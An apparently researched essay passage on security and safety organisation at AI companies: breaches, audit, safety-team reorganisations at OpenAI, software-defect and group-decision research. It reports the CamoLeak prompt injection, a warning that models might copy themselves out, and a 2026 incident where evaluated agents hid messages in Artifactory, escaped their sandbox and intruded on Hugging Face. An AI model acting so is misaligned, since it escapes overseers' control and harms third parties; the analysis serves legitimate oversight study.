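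OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared monorepo does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. If this is accurate, an intruder could not have copied the weights, which would be the worst theft, through the monorepo alone, but could still have learned a good deal about how OpenAI builds its systems. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources said that the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

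When employees have wide internal access, a few stolen accounts can expose the work of many teams. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and then reached internal systems including the monorepo. They reported the flaw to OpenAI. In a New York Times report carried by DT Next, one of them said the hack could also have given him full access to the company's Slack. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security.

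A more serious allegation followed in October, when US prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors have yet to prove these claims, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters. If the charge is true, the case also shows a limit of compartments, because a recorder picks up whatever people on the approved list say near it. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include hidden devices in conference rooms among the methods of attack they list.

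Other AI companies besides OpenAI have this problem too. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In late October, a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

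### AI agents that search internal files

The size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may once have deterred thieves. A disloyal engineer or an intruder could have spent weeks looking for the important parts, and might have been caught before finding them. AI agents can now search that much material quickly, so an employee can find far more than five years ago, even with the same access.

An internal AI assistant can also get around the company's access rules. If it can search every repository, it may include one team's secret method in an answer to someone on another team, without either person intending it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted instructions that made GitHub's coding assistant reveal source code and passwords from private repositories. The researchers did not need permission to read those repositories because the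 assistant already had it.

An AI assistant could itself be a threat. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model in use inside a company might try to copy itself out of the company's systems. A company will therefore underestimate the risk if it counts only its human employees when working out who can read a secret.

The obvious precaution is to limit an assistant's searches to what its user may already read, and to log unusual requests. But easy searching also makes wide sharing practical, and under this precaution a safety researcher's assistant would miss a warning in another team's compartment. The assistant could reply that a relevant document exists and name the person to ask, but for the most secret projects, even that reply would reveal something the company wanted to hide.

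## Separate safety teams or safety staff inside research teams

Who manages a safety researcher matters even when the researcher can read every file in the company. A researcher whose manager is also responsible for the launch date may find a danger but struggle to get anyone to act on it, while one in a separate safety department may hear about the danger only after the training team has finished its work.

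### The argument for separation

People with a deadline tend to read ambiguous evidence in favour of meeting it. For example, a research lead may have promised a model by the end of the month when a test weakly suggests that the model hides some of its abilities. Two more weeks of testing would make her miss the deadline and might find nothing. Her bonus and the sales department's plans depend on the deadline, while any harm from the model would fall mostly on strangers. She may sincerely decide that the test was faulty. A reviewer whose pay does not depend on the deadline has less reason to reach that conclusion.

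Banks and many other companies deal with this problem by dividing responsibility for risk among *three lines of defence*. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could do the same.

The people who make the product are the first line of defence and are responsible for its risks. At a large technology company these would be the managers of individual AI products, and at a smaller laboratory the senior researchers who lead projects. They look for dangers, test for weaknesses and limit access to risky models. Final responsibility rests with the executives in charge of research or product development. All of these people remain responsible even if the company creates a safety department.

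The second line consists of the specialists who oversee risk. They help the researchers and product managers but also monitor and challenge them. In Schuett's version, a chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of everyone else and reports to the board. Unlike the risk specialists, the auditors are not part of management, so they can still tell the board about a problem that the chief executive and the chief risk officer have agreed to ignore.

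The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which poor risk management had helped cause. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that large technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted it, though the large companies seemed to have internal auditors.

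### What internal audit would examine

An auditor at an AI company would have to check more than the accounts. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible work into three levels.

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly findings go out of date | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests of dangerous abilities reflect real behaviour, and whether filters block harmful answers under attack | Quickly, because models and attacks keep changing | Weak protection against theft of the weights |
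| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in live use | More slowly | How dangerous the model is, and whether the company should have released it |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, how concerns reach them, and who can override a safeguard | Slowest of all | Technical controls that fail even though the procedures look sound |

Governance audits are the cheapest, since they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but good documents can be misleading. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit agency hacked in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had not patched vulnerabilities it knew about.

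A governance audit could also produce the records needed to explain a failure. An auditor might pick ten warnings from the past year and trace what happened to each, before a disaster gives people a reason to defend themselves.

The company also has to choose between internal and outside auditors. Its own employees know the systems and can read secret material without it leaving the company, but few people understand both auditing and AI. A safety researcher who becomes an auditor may end up checking controls she helped design, so Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs access to more secrets and may not notice when engineers depart from the written procedure.

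Gomez and colleagues consider a mix of internal and external auditing the most flexible option. An internal chief auditor brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material from them. They compare this to METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This kept secrets inside Anthropic but made the review depend on the accuracy of the company's answers.

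Auditing is slow compared with AI development. Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, and a quick, limited review takes six to eight weeks. According to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so even a quick review could take up half the time between releases. Auditors are therefore better suited to checking whether anyone can stop a release than to reviewing every model before it goes out.

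The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The companies can decide whether internal auditors do this work.

### The argument for embedding

Much of a model's safety depends on choices engineers make early. For example, a post-training team might reward a model for finishing tasks in fewer words, which could shorten the written reasoning that monitors rely on to catch cheating. A safety specialist on the team could object at the planning meeting, when changing the reward takes an afternoon, whereas a reviewer in another department might not find out until the launch review, when fixing the problem means repeating weeks of training. By then, even a reviewer with no stake in the launch date would find it hard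 to insist on a fix.

A safety specialist on the research team also understands the work better than one on a separate safety team. She knows which results the engineers distrust, and she can read the code without asking for an explanation. Engineers are more likely to mention a strange result to someone they work with every day than to fill in a form for a department that might delay their project.

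Schuett reports that critics of the three lines of defence have noticed the same weaknesses in other industries. Risk specialists often lack the expertise to challenge the people they oversee, and may not realise that they see only what those people choose to show them. Extra reviewers can also make everyone less careful, because each person assumes someone else will catch problems.

But another of those criticisms counts against embedding. Risk specialists who work too closely with people seeking profit may come to share their attitude to risk. If this happens to staff in a separate department, it could happen faster to a specialist who sits among the engineers, shares their deadlines and depends on their manager for promotion. She might then explain away dangers, even though she would be the first to hear about them.

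OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026. In a memo to staff explaining the change, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, so it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quotes him telling Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

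Shorter release cycles do make late warnings a bigger problem, because a separate team has less time to catch up. They also put more pressure on everyone working towards a release, including safety staff. Chen's reasons therefore support bringing safety staff into research early, but they do not show why those staff should report to someone who also runs research.

### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

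OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying the company had prioritised "shiny products" over AI safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI then dissolved the team. If Leike was right, a named team with a senior leader had not given safety enough influence over the company's priorities.

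The number of people working on long-term safety at OpenAI also fell, by one former employee's estimate. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, and that only about 16 remained. He thought people were giving up one by one rather than leaving together.

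OpenAI closed a second team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team had advised OpenAI on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left, and part of its work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

By then OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it in September 2024 and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Its purpose was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, rather than to test models or decide whether they were safe to release. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams by February 2026. Achiam became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August.

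These three teams had different jobs, so each closure affected safety differently. A company can close a team that thinks about the distant future and still test its models well. The changes in July and August 2026 affected work much closer to that testing.

The July merger put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had led alignment research and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, a job that included testing for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain became his interim replacement and reported to Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

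In August, the Financial Times published its disputed report about OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to the report, OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July and senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Adnkronos' Italian summary of the report, adds that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed at the company to work on the risks of self-improving AI.

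OpenAI denied this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, and that they all reported to Jain.

The two accounts largely agree about who does the work but disagree about whether these people still form a team. In an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, Constantin (2026) noted that nobody disputes the division by subject, and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Constantin had originally argued that no single team could now see all the risks together, but OpenAI's answer implies that Jain can.

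The difference matters for dangers that fall under more than one specialty. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and attacks another company is both a cybersecurity problem and a sign that people are losing control of a model. Two specialists could each recognise only one of these problems, much as GM's engineers knew about the stalling cars while its investigators knew about the airbags. If the specialists meet every week and compare their findings, it hardly matters whether OpenAI calls them a team. If they only send separate reports to Jain, she has to notice the connection herself while running the rest of the department.

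### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether to approve each model, has more power than the risk specialists in Schuett's framework. But an officer who helped approve a model is badly placed to judge later whether the approval was a mistake.

Anthropic's channels for reporting breaches, and the staff criticism that its board receives with each Risk Report, partly make up for this. They serve some of the functions of internal audit, but they depend on an employee noticing a problem and deciding to write it down, whereas an auditor actively searches for problems.

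Shane Legg, a researcher and co-founder of Google DeepMind, leads its AGI Safety Council. He has the technical knowledge that separate risk departments often lack, and he is senior enough that researchers would find him hard to ignore. As a founder, he also has an interest in the laboratory's success.

Google has reportedly been moving its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, while OpenAI has moved its safety staff further into research. Google's team would no longer answer to the people who build the models, but it would be further from the development work, and a global affairs division has its own reasons to protect the company's reputation. Both moves worried critics, which suggests that the critics care less about where safety staff are placed than about whether those staff are losing influence.

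### Whether structure changed any outcome

Neither arrangement has good evidence behind it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines of defence reduce risk, despite their popularity. The nearest evidence is a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany, which covered only internal audit. Managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the survey was small and measured perceptions, and a badly designed audit could make managers feel safer without reducing risk. Researchers cannot easily experiment on the structure of whole companies, and comparisons are difficult because companies adopt the three lines in different ways.

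OpenAI's history does not show which structure is safer either, because too much changed at once. In the summer of the merger, the company lost Heidecke, Achiam, its head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). OpenAI was also training models faster, and those models were becoming more capable. If its safety work got worse afterwards, the cause could be the loss of experienced people or the pace of model development rather than the new reporting lines.

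The merger cannot have caused people to miss the first signs, in May, of that July's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages. Wired reported the merger on 10 July, more than six weeks later.

Preparations for the merger might still have distracted staff in early July. Axios cites Wired's description of a "messy reorganization" among the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models, just as the escapes came to light. The suspicion that staff were distracted is reasonable, but confirming it would require evidence that a specific person missed a specific warning because their job was changing.

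The same dates do little to support the earlier structure, because safety systems still had its own head on 5 July, when the information failed to reach the leaders of a security response. This failure fits Chen's complaint about poor coordination, but moving safety staff under a research executive would not obviously have put those leaders in touch with the team that saw the messages.

After its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI delayed its main reinforcement learning runs. Safety concerns could therefore still hold up research after the merger. But this delay followed an intrusion that the public already knew about. A better test would be whether Jain could get the same delay over a worrying result that only OpenAI's employees had seen.

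A company could collect this evidence itself. For each model, it could record when safety staff first saw the training plan, how often they asked for a change, and how often they got one. It could also track the later performance ratings of people who objected. Both Chen and the critics would expect safety staff to see plans earlier after a merger. Chen hopes staff would also get more changes, while the critics expect them to object less often or stop getting the changes they ask for.

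### Staff with two reporting lines

Some designs try to give safety staff both early knowledge of research and independence from the people who lead it. A safety specialist can work in a research team every day, with the research lead directing her ordinary tasks, while the head of safety sets her pay and decides on her promotion. If she and the research lead disagree about a danger, she takes the matter to the head of safety without bypassing her own manager.

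This arrangement fits easily with the three lines of defence. Research teams are supposed to manage their own risks, and a specialist who sits with them helps them do it. A separate department can still challenge their conclusions, and auditors can check both. Deciding who has the final say is harder, because a specialist with two reporting lines can raise a concern with two managers, but the reporting lines don't settle whose decision stands if the managers disagree.

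That choice also arises higher up. Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety. If a safety finding threatens a research deadline, Glaese may settle the conflict herself, and people above her may never learn of it. For this reason, Schuett's chief risk officer has a second reporting line to a board committee. This works best if the officer and the committee meet routinely. An officer who approaches the directors only in an emergency will put it off, because each visit looks like an accusation against the chief executive.

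A safety specialist with two bosses may get contradictory instructions, and she spends more time writing reports. A company with ten specialists cannot place one in each of forty teams, so it has to judge which projects are riskiest and may get this wrong. After several years, a specialist may also come to think like the rest of her team, even if someone outside it sets her pay. Moving her every year or two would help her stay independent, but she would lose some of the knowledge of the team's work that made her useful.

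A company can also bring in people it does not employ. By October 2026 Anthropic had announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, although it told employees not to share some information with them, including model architectures. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI said it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits. These visitors can learn about problems early without depending on a research lead for promotion. They still depend on the company for access, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

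Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, and described that communication as part of his work. OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to hesitate before answering an outside evaluator's questions. A company that wants them to answer needs to put in writing what they may share and through which channels, and to name someone who can quickly approve cases the rules don't cover.

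## Whether organisational structure predicts software defects and team errors

Evidence about reporting lines at AI companies is thin, partly because there are few such companies and they keep reorganising. Researchers know more about ordinary software, because they can count a program's failures after release and look up who wrote each part of it. Psychologists have also run controlled experiments on how groups use facts that only some members know.

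### Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis

In 1967 the programmer Melvin Conway submitted a paper to the Harvard Business Review arguing that any organisation that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organisation's pattern of communication. Conway recalls on his website that the journal rejected the paper because he had not proved this. A computing magazine published it the next year, and the claim became known as *Conway's law*.

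Two parts of a system rarely work together unless their designers agree on how the parts will connect. Teams that never communicate cannot reach that agreement, so either they keep their parts separate or the parts affect each other in ways nobody planned.

*How Do Committees Invent?* (Conway, 1968) argues that the designs of large systems are especially likely to break up. A manager who misses a deadline with money unspent looks incompetent, so managers add people. The number of possible communication links grows much faster than the number of people, so the manager then has to restrict who talks to whom, and the design breaks up along the same lines. Conway recommended organising a project around who needs to communicate. He also wanted organisations to stay flexible, because the first design is almost never the best, and changing the design changes who needs to communicate.

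Management researchers have tested a broader version of his idea, the *mirroring hypothesis*. It predicts that people whose tasks depend on each other will also have organisational ties, meaning they talk, work in the same place or have the same employer. Suppose Bob's task depends on Alice's, while Carol's is unconnected to either. A researcher can draw one grid marking which tasks depend on each other and another marking which people have ties. If the hypothesis is right, the marks will fall in the same squares, because Alice and Bob will have a tie and Carol will have none with either of them.

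*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies. Of the 50 that looked for this pattern in firms and industries, 35 found it clearly, 11 found it in part and four did not find it. But of the 18 studies of open collaborative projects, which mostly produced software, ten did not support the hypothesis. Some contributors to these projects worked together in brief bursts and then dispersed, and core developers worked on many parts of the code at once. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let these groups coordinate without the lasting ties that firms use.

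MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, did find support for the mirroring hypothesis in open-source software, but they asked a different question. They paired products from tightly and loosely organised groups and measured how much the parts of each product depended on one another. In every pair, the parts of the looser group's product were less dependent on one another. An open-source program can therefore have the structure Conway would expect, even if its contributors don't talk to each other where the mirroring hypothesis predicts they will.

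All of these findings are correlations. A company's departments may shape its product, or managers may create departments to suit an existing product. A simple count of studies also gives a small case study the same weight as a large survey.

Matching an organisation's structure to its product does not always help. Among 64 studies of firm performance, Colfer and Baldwin found 21 in which organisations that mirrored their products did well, 13 in which unmirrored ones did well, and six in which mirrored ones did badly. A company whose teams closely fit its current product may miss problems or opportunities that cut across teams. In one study Colfer and Baldwin cite, aircraft makers relied on working relationships that suited an older design, and the resulting flaws grounded two fleets.

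Firms in fast-changing industries often handled this by letting people learn about technology beyond their own tasks. All 20 studies of this approach, which Colfer and Baldwin call *partial mirroring*, reported good performance. That is some evidence against a strict need-to-know rule. But researchers like to study successful firms, as Colfer and Baldwin point out, so firms that tried this and failed may be missing. The studies also measured the firms' performance rather than their safety.

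Ten other studies described firms that divided work into modules before they understood how the parts affected each other. These firms did badly because they had to deal with unexpected connections as they appeared. AI developers don't understand the interactions inside their models well, so they could easily make the same mistake when they divide a training project into compartments.

### Predicting failures in Windows Vista

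Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, tested whether a company's organisation chart could predict which parts of a program would fail. They studied 3,404 components of Microsoft's Windows Vista. Several thousand engineers had worked on these components, which together contained more than 50 million lines of code. The researchers calculated eight measures for each component by combining the record of who had edited its code with Microsoft's staff database.

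| Measure | What it counts | Value for A.dll |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engineers | Current employees who edited the component | 32 |
| Number of ex-engineers | People who edited it and left before release | 0 |
| Edit frequency | All edits to its source code | 250 |
| Depth of master ownership | How far down the hierarchy there is a manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits | Level 2 (190 edits) |
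| Percentage of organisation contributing | That manager's staff as a share of the wider organisation | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Organisational code ownership | The share of edits that came from the organisation that owns the component | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| Overall organisation ownership | The share of the component's editors who work under that manager | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Organisation intersection factor | How many organisations made more than 10% of the edits | 2 |

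The researchers expected more failures in components that many people from many organisations had edited, and fewer where one small group did most of the work. They also expected problems when engineers left, because their replacements might not know why the code was written that way. On average, 31 engineers worked on each component that Vista inherited from earlier versions of Windows, and only two of them had worked on the same component in Windows Server 2003.

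They then used logistic regression, which gives each measure a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. They fitted the weights on a random two-thirds of the components and used them to predict which of the remaining third would be prone to failure in the six months after release. They classed a component as failure-prone if its probability was above 50%. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

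*Precision* is the share of flagged components that were failure-prone, and *recall* is the share of failure-prone components that the model flagged. Over the 50 splits, precision averaged 87% and recall 84%. The researchers also used all 3,404 components to compare the organisational model with five models built from more traditional measures.

| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
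| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Code churn (how much and how often the code changed) | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Code complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Test coverage (how much of the code the tests ran) | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

At these rates, 1,000 warnings from the organisational model would include 138 false alarms, compared with 214 from the churn model. Out of 1,000 failure-prone components, the organisational model would miss 160 and the model based on earlier bugs would miss 371.

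The organisational model outperforms the churn model by less than it outperforms most of the others. Both models use the number of times engineers edited a component, which describes the code's history as much as the company's structure. Some of the organisational model's success may come from that measure. Nagappan and colleagues found that all eight measures improved the prediction, but this does not show how much each one contributed.

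The study also cannot show that scattered ownership caused the failures. Managers may assign extra engineers to a component because it is difficult or already in trouble, in which case the difficulty explains both the number of engineers and the failures. A company could still use the measures to decide where to test more carefully, because they can predict failures even if scattered ownership doesn't cause them. Reorganising the company to reduce failures is much riskier, because it relies on scattered ownership being a cause.

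A later study found a similar pattern in both Vista and Windows 7. Its abstract, reprinted in Wilson (2011), *Don't Touch My Code!*, links failures to the number of inexperienced contributors and to the share of the work done by a component's main owner. All these measures count people who changed the code, so a safety researcher who reads a training team's code without editing it would not affect them. The Windows results therefore support clear ownership and are compatible with letting many people read the code.

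### Distance between offices

*Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared Windows Vista components written in several places with ones written mostly in one place. Microsoft's engineers wrote Vista in 59 buildings across three continents. One might expect the distributed components to fail more often, because people in different time zones can't easily talk in person.

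The distributed components had 9.2% more failures, but more people had usually worked on them. Adjusting for that reduced the gap to 4.6%, which was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056). Distribution alone explained about 2% of the variation in failures between components. Adding the number of developers raised this to 33%.

The adjustment could hide part of the effect of distance. If a company hires more people because a project is spread over several sites, those extra people are one way distance causes failures. But even the unadjusted gap was small. Bird and colleagues also checked whether managers had sent only the easy work to distant offices, and found little difference in code complexity.

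This result is compatible with the finding that organisational structure predicted failures, because physical distance was separate from organisational distance at Microsoft. Engineers in Hyderabad and Redmond might have the same direct manager, while two teams in the same building could answer to different executives and have different priorities. All sites also used the same tools and worked to the same release date. On average, one engineer made 49% of the changes to a component, so people usually knew whom to ask about it. Early in the project, experienced staff had moved from Redmond to India and helped the two sites trust each other.

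Bird and colleagues concluded that a single organisation working across the world would do better on a project than several organisations working in one place. They did not compare those two arrangements directly, and they had no evidence that Microsoft's practices caused the good results. The conclusion is still relevant to proposals to embed safety staff. A safety specialist who sits with the researchers but does not attend their planning meetings may learn less than one who works in another city and attends every meeting.

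### Facts that only one reviewer knows

The Windows studies measured who worked on the code, but not what people told each other. Psychologists have studied such communication more directly in *hidden profile* experiments. Researchers give each member of a group only some of the facts, divided so that the best option looks bad until the group combines what it knows.

Imagine four reviewers who have to decide whether to release an AI model. All four know its three benefits, but each knows only one of its four risks, a different one in each case. If every fact has equal weight, each reviewer has three reasons to release the model and one to wait, so all four favour release before they meet. Together they know of three benefits and four risks, so they should decide to wait.

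A meeting may not bring out every risk, even if everyone is honest. Suppose four reviewers all know the same three benefits, and each also knows one risk that the others don't. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, each benefit has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of coming up, because any of the four can raise it. Each risk has a 50% chance, because only one person can raise it. On average, the group will hear 2.8 benefits and two risks, and all four risks will come up in only one meeting out of 16.

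Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first experiment of this kind in 1985. Groups of four students chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. When every student received all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the same information among the students so that the best candidate's strengths were hard to see, fewer than a quarter did. The students mostly discussed information they all already had, and the discussion tended to strengthen their initial preferences.

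In *Twenty-five years of hidden profiles in group decision making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations. Talking in person rather than by computer made no clear difference.

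An earlier meta-analysis of 72 studies, which covered teams more broadly, found a correlation of 0.42 between sharing information and team performance (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009). The correlation was stronger for sharing facts that others lacked (0.50) than for talking openly in general (0.32). This suggests that open discussion alone may not bring out the facts a company needs.

Hidden-profile experiments are the best causal evidence on this subject, because researchers assign the facts at random and change nothing else. They show that groups make worse decisions when information is divided among their members. They do not show how often this happens at work, because the researchers designed each puzzle so that the unshared facts would reverse the answer. In a real company, the unshared facts may mostly support the same choice as the shared ones. In addition, most participants were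 students with little at stake, whereas professional reviewers can read documents beforehand and call an expert.

People can make the wrong choice even when they have all the relevant facts. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals all the facts in a hidden profile after they had formed a preference from part of them. Many kept their wrong choice because they judged the facts that supported it to be more important and more believable. A release committee can therefore hear about every risk and still misjudge the risks if its members have already decided.

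Both problems matter for bodies like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company. Such a group is useful because its members know different things, but this also makes a hidden profile possible. The chair could ask each member to write down the risks that only their team is likely to know about, and circulate the lists before anyone says whether they support the release. There is some support for this procedure in Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's finding that teams with more structured discussions shared more information.

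### How organisations treat bad news

People may also keep a fact to themselves because they fear the reaction. In *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004), Ron Westrum, a sociologist who studied safety in aviation and medicine, sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information. In a *pathological* organisation, people use information for personal power and punish whoever brings bad news. A *bureaucratic* organisation follows its rules and departmental boundaries, so it may listen to the messenger and then do nothing because the problem belongs to someone else. A *generative* organisation concentrates on its mission, trains people to report problems and investigates failures instead of looking for someone to blame.

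Westrum's types describe tendencies, and one company can contain all three. For example, a generative research team may work under a bureaucratic legal department. Willingness to report problems is also not enough, because structural secrecy can hide a danger from people who would gladly have reported it.

DORA, a research programme on software teams that now belongs to Google, turned Westrum's description into survey questions. These asked people how strongly they agreed, for example, that their team actively seeks information or does not punish people for bringing bad news. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on more than 23,000 survey responses over four years. Teams with more generative cultures reported faster software releases, quicker recovery from failures and better results for their organisations.

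This evidence is weaker than the large sample suggests. The same people rated both their team's culture and its performance, so someone who was happy at work might give high marks to both. Success could also make a team more relaxed about bad news. The result is also weak evidence about defects, because the main index in *Accelerate* leaves out the share of releases that caused a failure, which did not fit statistically with the other performance measures. An AI company that used DORA's questions would learn more by comparing the answers with its incident records than by asking staff how safe they think they are.

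### Teams that build machine-learning products

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou, Lewis and Kästner (2022) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. The interviewees described trouble at three points: deciding what the model should do, obtaining training data, and fitting the finished model into a product.

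Data scientists often received vague goals from people who did not know what a model could achieve. They also received data without a good description of where it came from or what the values meant. When they handed over the model, it was not always clear who should test whether it worked in the product. A data scientist might check the model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples and an engineer might check that the software ran, without anyone checking how the two worked together when customers used the product.

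In 2023, Nahar and colleagues combined findings from 50 papers on the experiences of more than 4,700 practitioners. Here too, practitioners reported problems with communication between specialists from different backgrounds, as well as technical problems such as unreliable data and the difficulty of specifying what a model should do. Their reports can show how a handover goes wrong, but not how many product failures these handovers caused. People who agree to talk about collaboration may also have had more trouble with it than most.

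Many of the interviewed teams built fairly small models for a single product, while a frontier AI company trains one model for many uses. But the handovers are similar, and somebody has to test the model with the tools and permissions it will have after release.

The Vista method would be harder for an AI company to copy. The Vista study compared 3,404 components, while an AI company releases only a few major models a year, and a flaw in a trained model rarely has a single location or author. The company could instead study the smaller things its staff build for each model, such as scoring programs, data filters and monitors. It could record how many teams changed each one and check whether those changed by more teams led to more incidents. It would have to count changes by AI agents separately, because an agent can make hundreds of edits for one engineer.

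A company that holds dozens of release reviews a year for models, features and internal tools could run an experiment by choosing half of them at random and requiring each reviewer to write down risks before discussion starts. If those reviews uncovered more risks than the others that only one team had known about, the company would have causal evidence from its own staff rather than from experiments in which students chose a hypothetical president.

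## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: who knew what, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and intruded on Hugging Face's systems. The only source on who knew what is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, whereas psychologists who study hidden facts in the laboratory decide this beforehand. The report dates what staff saw in the weeks before the intrusion, but it comes from the company at fault and leaves out most of what people told each other. It is still detailed enough to examine, at each step, whether staff failed to pass information on, misjudged it or overrode it.

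### From the first sighting to the intrusion

OpenAI meant these agents to work separately and gave many of them no internet access. During training in May, some began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal service they used to fetch software packages. OpenAI dates the first request for help to 12 May. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. "Around the same time", an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using this improvised message board.

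The report does not identify the team or explain whom it told. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board on 5 July, so apparently nobody passed the sighting on to them. The team may have mistaken an agent's note for a harmless oddity and seen no reason to report it.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself, and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. They had the main facts, so they seem to have misjudged them. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice, but probing the network can look like part of the task in a test of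 hacking ability.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. The next day responders discovered an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told the software's maker. Rebuilding Artifactory also wiped the message board, which OpenAI calls a side effect. The board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for the response.

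Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier. This is the clearest case of staff not passing on a fact, and sharing it did not require research to communicate with security. The compromised server, which Turner called a decoy, may also have distracted the leaders. It was a visible problem that they knew how to fix, and fixing it could make the danger seem to be over.

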